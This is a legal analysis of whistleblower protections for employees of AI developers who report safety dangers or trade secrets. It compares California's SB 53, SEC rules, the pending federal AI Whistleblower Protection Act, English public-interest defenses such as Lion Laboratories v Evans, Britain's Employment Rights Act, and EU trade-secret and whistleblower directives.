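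### Violations that SB 53 creates

SB 53 also helps employees by making more of a developer's conduct illegal. LawAI lists the act's main duties:

- A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a justification if it makes a material change.
- A developer must publish a report on a new model's features and risks before it deploys the model.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
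- A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them.

A breach of any of these duties violates the law, so every employee of the developer, covered or not, can report it under section 1102.5. A breach also meets the federal immunity's requirement of a suspected violation, so the immunity covers any trade secrets in a confidential report. An employee who isn't covered still has to worry about subdivision (g) if her report contains trade secrets.

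If a large developer's framework promises a second round of tests for biological weapons risks and the company skips it, an engineer can report that as an illegal act. But the protection depends heavily on what the company chose to promise. A vague framework gives staff fewer violations to report, and a company that wants to drop a test can change its framework and publish its reasons.

A hypothetical case that Bullock and Arnold wrote before SB 53 passed shows how much an employee's protection can still depend on the details. A company learns that users can easily get its new model to plan cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. It adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. The danger probably doesn't count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because people direct the attacks and the damage is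 far below $1 billion. The false statement might not violate the law either, since its ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk. An employee who reported the company would have a much stronger claim to protection if its published framework had promised stronger safeguards against such attacks.

### Whether SB 53 is too narrow

OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls the act an improvement but says it does not go far enough. LawAI makes the most detailed case for this view. It considers the threshold of more than 50 casualties unprecedented and notes that New York protects reports of a danger to even one person. Employees also can't estimate the likely death toll of a new kind of accident very precisely.

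The requirement of a single incident excludes harm that builds up gradually. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in thousands of users might cause many deaths without any single incident meeting the threshold. The list of conduct also excludes some sudden disasters. A model that gave terrorists excellent instructions for conventional explosives wouldn't qualify, however many people the explosives killed. The Institute for Law & AI used this example to criticize the earlier draft, and it also applies to the final text.

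Another criticism is that a protected report may achieve little. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act against a danger that breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change its behavior.

LawAI criticizes SB 53 for not protecting family members, which matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI. But section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because a family member made a report that the section protects, so the gap mainly concerns reports of dangers that break no law.

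There were reasons to keep SB 53 narrow. California's governor had vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought SB 53 had plainly been written to minimize controversy. Some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of SB 53, and the Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition before its April 2025 hearing. LawAI also acknowledged that employees responsible for managing these risks are often best placed to judge them, so protecting only those employees may produce better reports.

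Lawmakers also have to protect legitimate secrets, which is a good reason to limit who may receive a report but not to set a high casualty threshold. The attorney general is no more likely to leak a training method from a report about 40 possible deaths than from one about 60. Illinois protects reports of danger in every industry without a casualty threshold, which suggests that a lower one is workable.

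### The SEC rule and the OpenAI complaint

A different approach is to punish companies for writing agreements that silence people. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces federal securities law, does this through Rule 21F-17. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the commission about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a company can break the rule by imposing a silencing agreement, even if nobody stays silent because of it. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule, one of which led to an $18 million penalty.

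In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. They made four main allegations:

- The bans on disparagement made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the terms violated securities rules.
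- Employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms from its exit paperwork. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint. Its investigations are usually confidential, so the lack of an announcement isn't evidence that it found the agreements lawful.

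The rule helps with AI safety only when the danger also involves a possible securities violation. That could happen if a developer raised money by telling investors that a model had passed tests it had failed. An employee could report the false statement to the SEC, and her confidentiality agreement couldn't lawfully stop her. The federal immunity would cover trade secrets in a confidential report, because she would be reporting a suspected violation of law. If the company hadn't misled investors about the risk, the rule would give her very little protection.

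The SEC can still act under the rule before any employee takes a risk, an advantage that whistleblower statutes often lack. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, which found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage whistleblowing even when no court would enforce them. SB 53 takes part of this approach by forbidding developers to make some contracts, but only for covered employees.

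### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would protect AI employees throughout the country. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill protects current and former employees and contractors who report any of the following, or conduct they reasonably believe to be one of them:

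- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology

The danger does not have to involve a minimum number of deaths or a listed type of disaster. An employee who warned that a model could escape its test environment would not have to estimate that this would cause a billion dollars of damage. An engineer who reported weak security around model weights would not have to show a violation or any wider danger.

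Protected disclosures include those made to regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to address the problem. An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for her other losses and legal costs.

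In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" would require an employee to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. They want Congress to remove the phrase, which has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law. Their criticism is persuasive, though they may overstate the burden, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief. An employee who knew that her company had ignored a failed safety test would have little trouble meeting that standard, but one who thought its new safeguards were too weak would be in a less certain position.

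Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 that posed no obvious danger would have no claim under the federal bill, although California law would protect her. They would also extend the bill's protection to staff of outside evaluation organizations, who often test a developer's models without being its employees or contractors. In their August article, Sayidali and colleagues argue that the bill should also expressly forbid companies to take back equity, because a court might otherwise decide that shares in a private company are too speculative to count as a loss.

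### Trade secrets and waivers in the Senate bill

S. 1792 doesn't mention trade secrets, and it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. This could undermine the bill where employees most need it. Suppose an engineer reports a legal but dangerous model and includes a secret training method in her report. Because she doesn't suspect a violation of law, she has no federal immunity, and her company argues that the disclosure was misappropriation and therefore not a lawful act. If a court agreed, she could lose both the trade secret case and her protection from dismissal.

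She could reply that a court might read "lawful" as excluding burglary or hacking, but not a confidential report of the kind the bill describes. Congress would have achieved little if a company could defeat the protection by finding a trade secret in the report. The bill also calls a failure to respond to danger an "AI violation", but that label alone probably wouldn't give her immunity, because the immunity requires a violation of *law* and the bill doesn't make the failure illegal. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

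Bullock and Arnold think the bill balances safety and secrecy sensibly, because it protects reports of danger only if they go to officials or stay within the company. Their assessment is fair as to whom the employee may tell, but it leaves open whether she may include the secret technical evidence.

The bill also provides that no contract can waive or alter its rights and remedies, and that an employer can't force an employee into arbitration before she seeks relief. Bullock and Arnold say this clearly resolves the problem of nondisclosure agreements. The bill should prevent a company from using an agreement to defeat a retaliation claim, but its effect on a company that sues for breach of contract is slightly less clear, because it prohibits retaliation without expressly making the employee immune from damages. The employee would argue that the lawsuit is retaliation. Unlike the SEC rule,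 the bill wouldn't penalize a company merely for writing a silencing agreement.

### The bill's progress to December 2026

In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold considered the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chair of the responsible Senate committee to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. OnLabor notes that more than thirty senators of both parties belong to a caucus on whistleblower protection. Even so, neither house had passed the bill by the start of December 2026.

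In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 itself by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's was probably one of them. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

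Lawmakers were still negotiating the defense bill on December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), so the amendment had not become law. If Congress passes neither measure before its term ends on January 3, 2027, S. 1792 will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, so the bill's Democratic sponsors would be in the majority, but they would need time for a new committee process.

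A rival proposal, the Great American AI Act, could also affect state protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues say its whistleblower protections share the strengths of Grassley's "to an extent." Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to publish plans for severe risks and report incidents. Trahan's office said the act would federalize frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

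If Congress displaced SB 53's duties, employees could no longer rely on breaches of them as violations of law. Federal duties would replace them only to the extent that they required the same conduct, though breaching a federal duty would count as a violation under both section 1102.5 and the federal immunity. Lau and colleagues report in their November account that Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only less stringent state laws. That version would be considerably safer for employees in California.

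### New York and Illinois

General whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois already protect reports of danger. New York's law covers contractors as well as employees, according to LawAI. A tester in either state could report a model that might kill ten people without first having to identify a violation of law. Testers in California have no equivalent statutory protection, though most leading developers are based there.

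Both states have also passed frontier safety laws. New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. If a developer breaches one of these laws, its employees have a violation to report, and the federal immunity applies to that report as it does to a report of an SB 53 breach.

An employee whom no statute protects may still sue if her dismissal violated a clearly established public policy. Courts in many states allow such claims, and protecting public safety often counts as a public policy. The Institute for Law & AI warns that even lawyers have trouble predicting the result because it depends so much on the court and the facts.

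### The laws compared

| Law | Danger or violation covered | Protected recipients | Effect on contracts | Effect on trade secret claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal immunity, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) | Suspected violation of any law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence | Unsettled | Bars liability under federal and state trade secret law |
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Violation of a statute, rule or regulation | Government agencies, public bodies holding inquiries, supervisors and colleagues with authority | Bars rules and policies that prevent reports, but does not name contracts | No immunity; an employer may be able to fire someone whose report reveals a trade secret |
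| SB 53, Labor Code § 1107.1 | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors and covered employees with authority | Bars contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting | No express immunity; federal immunity available if she suspects a violation |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible securities violation | SEC | Bars agreements that impede reports | No immunity of its own; federal immunity available for confidential reports |
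| S. 1792 (not enacted) | Federal AI violation, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors and colleagues with authority | No contract can waive its rights | No immunity; protects only a "lawful act" |
| Illinois and New York general whistleblower laws | Violation of law, or substantial and specific danger | Government agencies and supervisors, among others | A court may refuse to enforce a conflicting contract on public policy grounds | Federal claims remain possible if she suspects no violation |

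## Public-interest and iniquity defenses to breach of confidence

English judges have developed a defense to *breach of confidence*, the claim for misusing information received under a duty of confidence. The defense can cover the disclosure of secret information about a danger that breaks no law, which the American statutes mostly leave out. The claimant normally has to prove that the information was confidential, that the defendant received it in circumstances that imposed a duty of confidence, and that she used it without permission to the claimant's detriment. The duty usually comes from a contract, but a court can impose it without one, so an employee whose confidentiality agreement is void may still need the defense.

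### From fraud to misconduct

The defense began as a narrow rule about *iniquity* (wrongdoing). In *Gartside v Outram* (1857), a business tried to stop a former sales clerk from disclosing information about it, and he answered that it had defrauded its customers. The judge, Vice-Chancellor Wood, said that there is "no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity". Otherwise a fraudster could bind everyone who learned of the fraud to silence, and nobody could prevent it or bring him to justice. Koomen's mid-1990s article, *Breach of Confidence and the Public Interest Defence*, points out that on this reasoning the clerk had no duty of confidence at all, so it didn't matter whom he told.

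In *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill* (1967), a laundry company's sales manager resigned and gave company documents to a newspaper. He alleged that laundries had agreed to keep prices up without registering the agreement as the law required, and that a circular had misled customers about the reason for a price rise. Lord Denning rejected the company's argument that only a crime or fraud could excuse the disclosure, and extended the defense to other misconduct that the public interest justified revealing. He added that the recipient should have a proper interest in the information, though he thought some misdeeds might justify telling the press. He left open whether the defense would protect someone who acted out of spite or sold the story. The court decided only that the manager had an arguable defense.

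The need for misconduct was a serious obstacle to disclosures about unsafe products. In *Distillers v Times Newspapers* (1975), the judge barred a newspaper publisher from using confidential documents about thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects. He did so partly because he thought that even proven negligence by the manufacturer would not be the kind of misconduct that justified disclosure. As Koomen objects, information can reveal a threat to public health whether or not anyone intended harm. An AI developer with a badly designed safety test may be guilty of nothing worse than negligence, so this decision would have given little protection to an employee who disclosed the test's faults.

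### The breath-testing case

In *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal removed the requirement that a disclosure reveal misconduct. Lion made the Intoximeter 3000, a device that police used to measure drivers' alcohol levels. Two former employees took four internal documents to the press, indicating faults that could have led to the wrongful conviction of a significant number of drivers. Lion obtained an injunction against the two and Express Newspapers, but the Court of Appeal lifted it.

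Nobody disputed that the documents were confidential or that the employees had taken them without permission. Lion mainly argued that it had done nothing seriously wrong. Lord Justice Griffiths could see "no sensible reason" to limit the defense to wrongdoing by the company. He thought the iniquity rule had developed only because most disclosures worth protecting exposed disgraceful or criminal behavior.

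Lord Justice Stephenson imagined a case in which Lion had warned the police that the device was unreliable, and the police had decided to keep using it. Lion would be blameless, but the public would have just as much interest in knowing. He thought the real case was special because the device might help punish people for offenses they hadn't committed.

The court was deciding whether to keep the injunction until trial, so it didn't rule on whether the device was faulty. On March 26, 1984, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, told Parliament that its evidence suggested the claim of false readings was "not a valid criticism" (Hansard, 1984). That was also the last day of the appeal hearing (*Lion Laboratories Ltd. v. Evans and Others*, ICLR, 1984).

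The Home Office then arranged six months of monitoring and appointed an Oxford pharmacologist to review it independently. The resulting study, *Report performance Lion Intoximeter 3000 and Camic Breath Analyser*, covered 41,565 cases. A minister reported in Hansard (1986) that the study had found Lion's device and a rival one "fundamentally acceptable" and that they did not put drivers unjustly in jeopardy, though engineers were still working on modifications it had recommended. The employees' worst fear was therefore probably mistaken. They could defeat the injunction without being right, because they had raised a serious question about a device that could lead to people losing their liberty.

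### Why a faulty safety evaluation is similar

A developer in London tests each new model to see whether it helps users make biological weapons. Two of its testers discover that the test misses many dangerous answers. They write memos about the problem, but their managers sincerely disagree and continue to publish reassuring results. The developer hasn't broken any law.

*Lion Laboratories* is the closest precedent for disclosing those memos. The secret in that case was also a company's internal doubt about its own measurements. Outsiders relied on the measurements and couldn't easily check them, and the people at risk from an error had no say in how the company tested its product. The testers would need credible evidence that the test was unreliable and that people could be hurt because others trusted it. They wouldn't have to prove that their managers had acted dishonestly, or even that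 the model was dangerous.

The comparison with Lion is limited because police were already using the Intoximeter on drivers, while the danger from a model may depend on what some unknown person does with it later. Disclosure could also do more harm. At worst, the Lion documents helped a guilty driver dispute his reading, but a memo that quotes a model's dangerous answers could help someone build a pathogen.

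English judges have not always been careful about the risk that a disclosure will itself harm the public. In *Hubbard v Vosper* (1972), Lord Denning allowed a former Scientologist to publish confidential course material partly because he thought it dangerous. Koomen finds it odd to justify publishing information by its potential to harm the public. A judge would have a stronger reason for caution about a failed test of an AI model's answers on biological weapons, and might allow the testers to reveal the failure but not how to get the dangerous answers.

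### Balancing secrecy against disclosure

The leading case, usually called *Attorney General v Guardian Newspapers (No 2)*, concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the security service MI5. The British government sued newspapers that had reported on the book or published extracts. In 1988, the House of Lords refused to ban further reporting because the book was already on sale around the world and its contents were no longer secret. The full judgments are published under the name *Attorney General v Observer Ltd and ors* (1990).

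Two of the judges also explained how the defense works for private secrets. Lord Goff said that a public interest in disclosure can outweigh the public interest in keeping confidences. Lord Griffiths said that once a private claimant has proved the elements of its claim, the person who disclosed the information must prove that a stronger public interest justified the disclosure.

The Spycatcher judgments set two further limits that matter to an AI employee. An allegation can justify disclosure only if, after whatever investigation is reasonably open to the recipient, it appears credible and appears to come from a reliable source. The disclosure must also be no wider than its justification. Lord Griffiths noted that Wright's grave accusations filled only a few pages and couldn't justify a whole book about how MI5 operated. By the same reasoning, a failed safety test wouldn't justify publishing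 the training method described in the same file.

In *Prince of Wales v Associated Newspapers* (2006), the Court of Appeal set a stricter test. The court must decide whether it is in the public interest to breach the duty of confidence, not merely whether the information is of public interest. The value of people keeping their promises counts against disclosure.

### Telling a regulator or a newspaper

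A court may find that an employee was justified in telling a regulator but not in telling a newspaper. In *Francome v Mirror Group* (1984), a newspaper had illegal recordings of a jockey's telephone calls, which it said implicated him in wrongdoing. The Court of Appeal thought the newspaper might be justified in giving the information to the police or another suitable body, but saw no reason to let it publish.

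In *Re a Company's Application* (1989), a former employee of a financial adviser planned to report the firm to its regulator and the tax authority. The judge allowed him to tell each body about matters it was responsible for, but banned disclosure to anyone else. The judge reasoned that groundless allegations would do the firm little harm because the regulator would drop them, and that if the allegations were sound, the regulator might have found the evidence itself in a spot check. Koomen thinks this underestimates the harm, since even a baseless report can cost a firm money to answer and leave the regulator suspicious.

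Unlike the previous two cases, *W v Edgell* (1990) involved a danger without wrongdoing. Lawyers for a man detained after killing five people commissioned a report from Edgell, a psychiatrist, to support their client's application for release. They withdrew the application when the report was unfavorable. Edgell was worried about the man's interest in explosives and sent the report to the hospital, and a copy went to the Home Office. The Court of Appeal held that this was lawful. A professional who reasonably fears that officials will make a dangerous decision because they lack information may tell the responsible authorities. Lord Justice Bingham added that giving the report to a newspaper would have been unlawful.

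*Edgell* may be a better guide than *Lion Laboratories* for a tester who reports to the government in confidence. Like Dr Edgell, she would be a professional warning about a risk she had assessed herself, and officials might otherwise decide whether to rely on a model without knowing what she knows. *Lion Laboratories* would be more useful to her if she had gone to the press.

Griffiths LJ, by then Lord Griffiths, cited *Lion Laboratories* in the *Spycatcher* case as an example of justified media publication, but there are few others. Koomen argues that the employees could have gone to the police or the Home Office first. Their best answer would have been that the Home Office was publicly defending the device. An AI employee would be in a similar position if the relevant ministry had already dismissed her concern.

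### The Employment Rights Act

A tester who has a good defense to breach of confidence can still lose her job, so she also needs protection from retaliation. In Britain, that protection comes from the whistleblower rules that the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Under section 43B of the 1996 Act, she must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed failures, including that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is likely to be endangered.

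This ground requires no violation of law, and it covers danger to "any individual", with no casualty threshold like the one in California's SB 53. The act also covers former workers.

The word "likely" could exclude warnings about improbable harms. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an appeal tribunal considering another of the listed failures took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A tester who sees a 5% chance that a model will contribute to a massacre doesn't think a massacre is likely in that sense. She would argue that exposing people to such a risk already endangers them. This seems right in ordinary English, but a tribunal might not accept it.

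The conditions become harder to meet as the disclosure goes further from the employer:

| Recipient | Main conditions beyond section 43B |
|---|---|
| The employer (s 43C) | None |
| A legal adviser (s 43D) | She is seeking legal advice |
| A regulator on the official list (s 43F) | She reasonably believes that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true |
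| Anyone else, including a journalist (s 43G) | She reasonably believes the information is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also have told the employer or a listed regulator already, expect retaliation if she does, or expect a cover-up where no regulator is listed |
| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious (s 43H) | The same conditions on truth, gain and reasonableness, but no need to have tried anyone else first |

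Section 43H may protect an employee who discloses a catastrophic danger, but the tribunal itself must find that the failure was exceptionally serious. Her reasonable belief that it was is not enough. The tribunal must also consider whom she told, so a confidential approach to a government scientist would be easier to defend than a media interview.

Employees of AI developers have no obvious regulator to tell. The Health and Safety Executive can receive protected disclosures, although it doesn't enforce the whistleblowing law, according to HSE's *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers*. But it mainly deals with risks from work activities, and a chatbot that helps a stranger make a weapon doesn't fit that role well. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, doesn't appear to be on the official list of bodies that can receive such disclosures. A tester who wrote to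 it might have to meet the conditions of section 43G or 43H, as she would if she went to a journalist.

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer that would stop her from making a protected disclosure. It applies to settlements as well as employment contracts. An exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop a London employee who met the act's conditions from making such a disclosure. Under section 204, this holds even if foreign law governs her employment.

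The section doesn't mention claims that arise without a contract. An employee would rely on the public-interest defense against those claims, and a judge would probably hesitate to hold her liable for a disclosure that Parliament had chosen to protect. An American parent company might still sue her in the United States, where the court would not necessarily apply the British act.

The latest reform, the Employment Rights Act 2025, does little to protect disclosures about AI safety. It added sexual harassment to the list of failures in section 43B from April 2026, and it provides for voiding agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. Staff at Google DeepMind and other developers in London benefit from these changes, but the health and safety ground is unchanged.

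### Australia's narrower approach

Australian judges were more skeptical of the English defense, and Koomen found that they took three approaches. Some adopted the defense, while others balanced the competing interests only if the information revealed an iniquity. Justice Gummow took the narrowest view, requiring that the information concern a crime, civil wrong or serious misdeed of public importance, and that the recipient have a real and direct interest in putting it right.

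The employees in *Lion Laboratories* would probably have lost under Gummow's rule, because they went to the press and didn't accuse Lion of wrongdoing. An employee reporting a lawful but dangerous model would have the same problem. Article 5 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive also refers to misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity.

### American common law

American law has a similar idea, but courts have used it much less. Comment c to section 40 of the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* recognizes a privilege to disclose another person's trade secret in some circumstances. Under the comment, the privilege is likely to cover information "relevant to public health or safety", to a crime or tort, or to other matters of substantial public concern. A court should consider the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person who disclosed the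 information obtained it.

As written, the Restatement privilege is about as broad as the defense in *Lion Laboratories*. A tester who reported a danger that broke no law could argue that her disclosure was privileged and therefore wasn't misappropriation. But the Restatement doesn't bind courts, and her employer would reply that Congress limited the Defend Trade Secrets Act's specific immunity to suspected violations of law. The privilege is probably more useful against a state claim than a federal one.

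A separate rule applies to contract claims. Under section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a court can refuse to enforce a term if a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, so close cases favor the employer.

In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying firm had promised to keep its survey of an oil well confidential. The survey showed that the well slanted under a neighbor's land, and the neighbor found out. The well's owners sued the firm for breach of contract. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because enforcing it would discourage people from disclosing crimes. The decision helps an employee who exposes wrongdoing, but offers little support to one who discloses a danger that involves no illegal conduct.

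*Baker v. General Motors* (1998) concerned Ronald Elwell, an engineer who had spent years studying vehicle fires for General Motors. As part of a settlement between him and the company, a Michigan court barred him from testifying against it without its consent. The family of a woman who had died in a burning Chevrolet then called him as a witness in Missouri. The Supreme Court held that the Michigan order couldn't prevent him from testifying there. The ruling was about the power of one state's courts over another's, so it gave him no general right to disclose what he knew to reporters.

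The nearest American parallel to an AI developer's employee who discloses safety risks is probably Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. He accused the company of manipulating nicotine in cigarettes, which were legal but dangerous. In November 1995 it sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement, and a Kentucky court temporarily ordered him to stay silent. He testified in Mississippi anyway. CBS had delayed broadcasting an interview with him because its lawyers feared a suit for encouraging him to break the agreement. The company dropped its case in 1997 as part of a settlement with state governments, so no court decided whether the danger to public health excused his disclosures.

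Other cases favored the employer. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), a federal appeals court saw some merit in a public policy exception for whistleblowers, but held an employee liable under her confidentiality agreement because she had copied far more files than she could justify. Public policy may also not protect an employee from being fired. In *Geary v. United States Steel* (1974), a salesman had warned his superiors that a type of steel pipe was dangerous. The company withdrew the pipe and dismissed him. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected his claim, noting that he wasn't an expert on product safety and had bypassed his immediate superiors. An AI tester could more easily claim relevant expertise, but many would have to admit that they had also bypassed their immediate superiors.

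### How far an employee can rely on the defense

Judges apply the public-interest defense after the employee has acted, and they have reached different conclusions on similar facts. English judges were sure that publishing *Spycatcher* could not have been justified if its contents had still been secret. In the Australian litigation over the same book, Justice Kirby thought the British government could hardly overcome the case for disclosure. In *British Steel v Granada* (1980), the House of Lords refused to excuse the disclosure of 250 documents showing that managers and government intervention had contributed to a state company's enormous losses. The public had heard a different account of those losses, much as the laundry's customers had allegedly been misinformed in *Initial Services*.

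According to Koomen, Gummow quoted with approval an Australian barrister who called the defense "an invitation to judicial idiosyncrasy". This is a serious objection for an employee, who needs to know before she speaks whether the defense will protect her. In England, she would usually also have to pay much of the other side's legal costs if she lost.

The argument for a flexible test is that legislators can't list every danger in advance. Lord Griffiths doubted that it was wise to write rules for "widely differing and as yet unforeseen circumstances". In 1979, another English judge, Vice-Chancellor Megarry, gave the example of an employee who learns of an impending chemical disaster that is nobody's fault and that the authorities know nothing about. He thought there might be good reason for the employee to tell them. His reasoning did not depend on a statute about chemical disasters, and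 a judge today could apply it to an AI system.

SB 53's single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up gradually, but an English judge could weigh such harm against the developer's interest in secrecy.

The defense is also more predictable than its critics suggest when an employee goes to an appropriate authority. *Francome*, *Re a Company* and *Edgell* all support a limited report to a body that can act on it, and most of the uncertainty is about disclosures to the press. An employee with credible evidence of a serious danger, who tells only responsible officials and leaves out secrets they don't need, has a fairly strong defense in England even if no law has been broken. Her employment protection is less certain because Britain has not clearly designated an official body to receive warnings about AI. A minister could fix that by adding one to the list of prescribed persons under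 section 43F, without a new act of Parliament or a new definition of danger.

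## European Union law on trade secrets and whistleblowing

European Union law can protect an employee who reveals a trade secret from a lawsuit and dismissal if she is exposing a breach of EU rules. This protection comes from two directives, which set results that each member state must achieve through its own statutes, together with the AI Act, a regulation that applies directly.

### How the three laws fit together

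The Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) lets companies sue people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose their secrets. Breaking a contractual duty is enough to make a disclosure unlawful, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. However, Article 5(b) requires a court to dismiss the claim if the defendant revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest.

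Abazi (2016) writes that the European Commission's first draft of the Trade Secrets Directive showed little regard for whistleblowers and that the European Parliament pushed for better exceptions. IP-Watch's *EU Council Green Lights Trade Secrets Directive* (2016) reports that some critics still found the result weak and that the Council, which represents the member states, said national authorities would decide whether a disclosure had been necessary. The exception for whistleblowers defeats only claims under the directive, so it doesn't stop a company from firing a whistleblower or suing over confidential information that isn't a trade secret.

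The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects whistleblowers from liability and bans retaliation against them. Under Article 21, a person who meets the directive's conditions does not "incur liability of any kind" for her report, whether the company sues over trade secrets, breach of secrecy, copyright or defamation. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had good grounds for its actions. Article 24 prevents any agreement from waiving these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's couldn't remove them. Contractors, job applicants and former employees can all qualify.

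Article 21 also provides that a disclosure of trade secrets that meets the directive's conditions is lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive. The employee therefore doesn't have to prove separately that she acted in the public interest.

The Whistleblower Directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety and consumer protection. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends it to infringements of the AI Act. An engineer reporting such an infringement would rely mainly on the Whistleblower Directive and could fall back on Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive against a trade secret claim.

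### The conditions for protection

The employee must have **reasonable grounds** to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. Reasonable suspicions count, and so do breaches that haven't happened yet but are "very likely to occur". This likelihood test applies to the breach rather than the harm it might cause, so a tester who sees a 5% chance that a model will contribute to a massacre can qualify if the company is clearly breaking a rule about managing that risk. She would have more trouble under the British act, where the danger itself may have to be likely.

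**Necessity.** The employee must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. If an evaluation report shows that a company ignored a serious risk, she can probably disclose the scores and enough of the method to show that the test was sound. Disclosing a description of the model's architecture from the same folder would usually be unnecessary, and she could be liable for it.

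An employee can report through her company's internal channel or go directly to an authority that her country has designated. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on its substance within three months. The designated authority has three months to respond, or six in justified cases, and may use or disclose trade secrets in the report only as far as proper follow-up requires. Under Article 6(4), employees who report to EU bodies qualify for protection on the same terms as those who report to a national authority.

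**Public disclosure.** Article 15 protects an employee who goes public in any of these situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it risks irreversible damage.
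- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because the company might destroy evidence.

The second situation could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a developer, in breach of its duties under the AI Act, is about to publish the weights of a model that failed a biological weapons test. Nobody can recall published weights, so the damage would be irreversible. An engineer could tell a newspaper about the failed test, though she would struggle to show that printing the model's dangerous answers was necessary. Koivula and Koch, in an overview for the Future of Life Institute, warn that member states have implemented the right to go public differently and often treat it as a last resort.

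### Unlawful access and classified information

Article 21(3) excuses an employee from liability for acquiring or accessing the information she reports, unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence". The company could not hold her liable for reading an evaluation report that company policy barred her from opening, but prosecutors could still charge her under national criminal law if she broke into a colleague's account. The American immunity is narrower on its face, because it does not excuse unlawful access.

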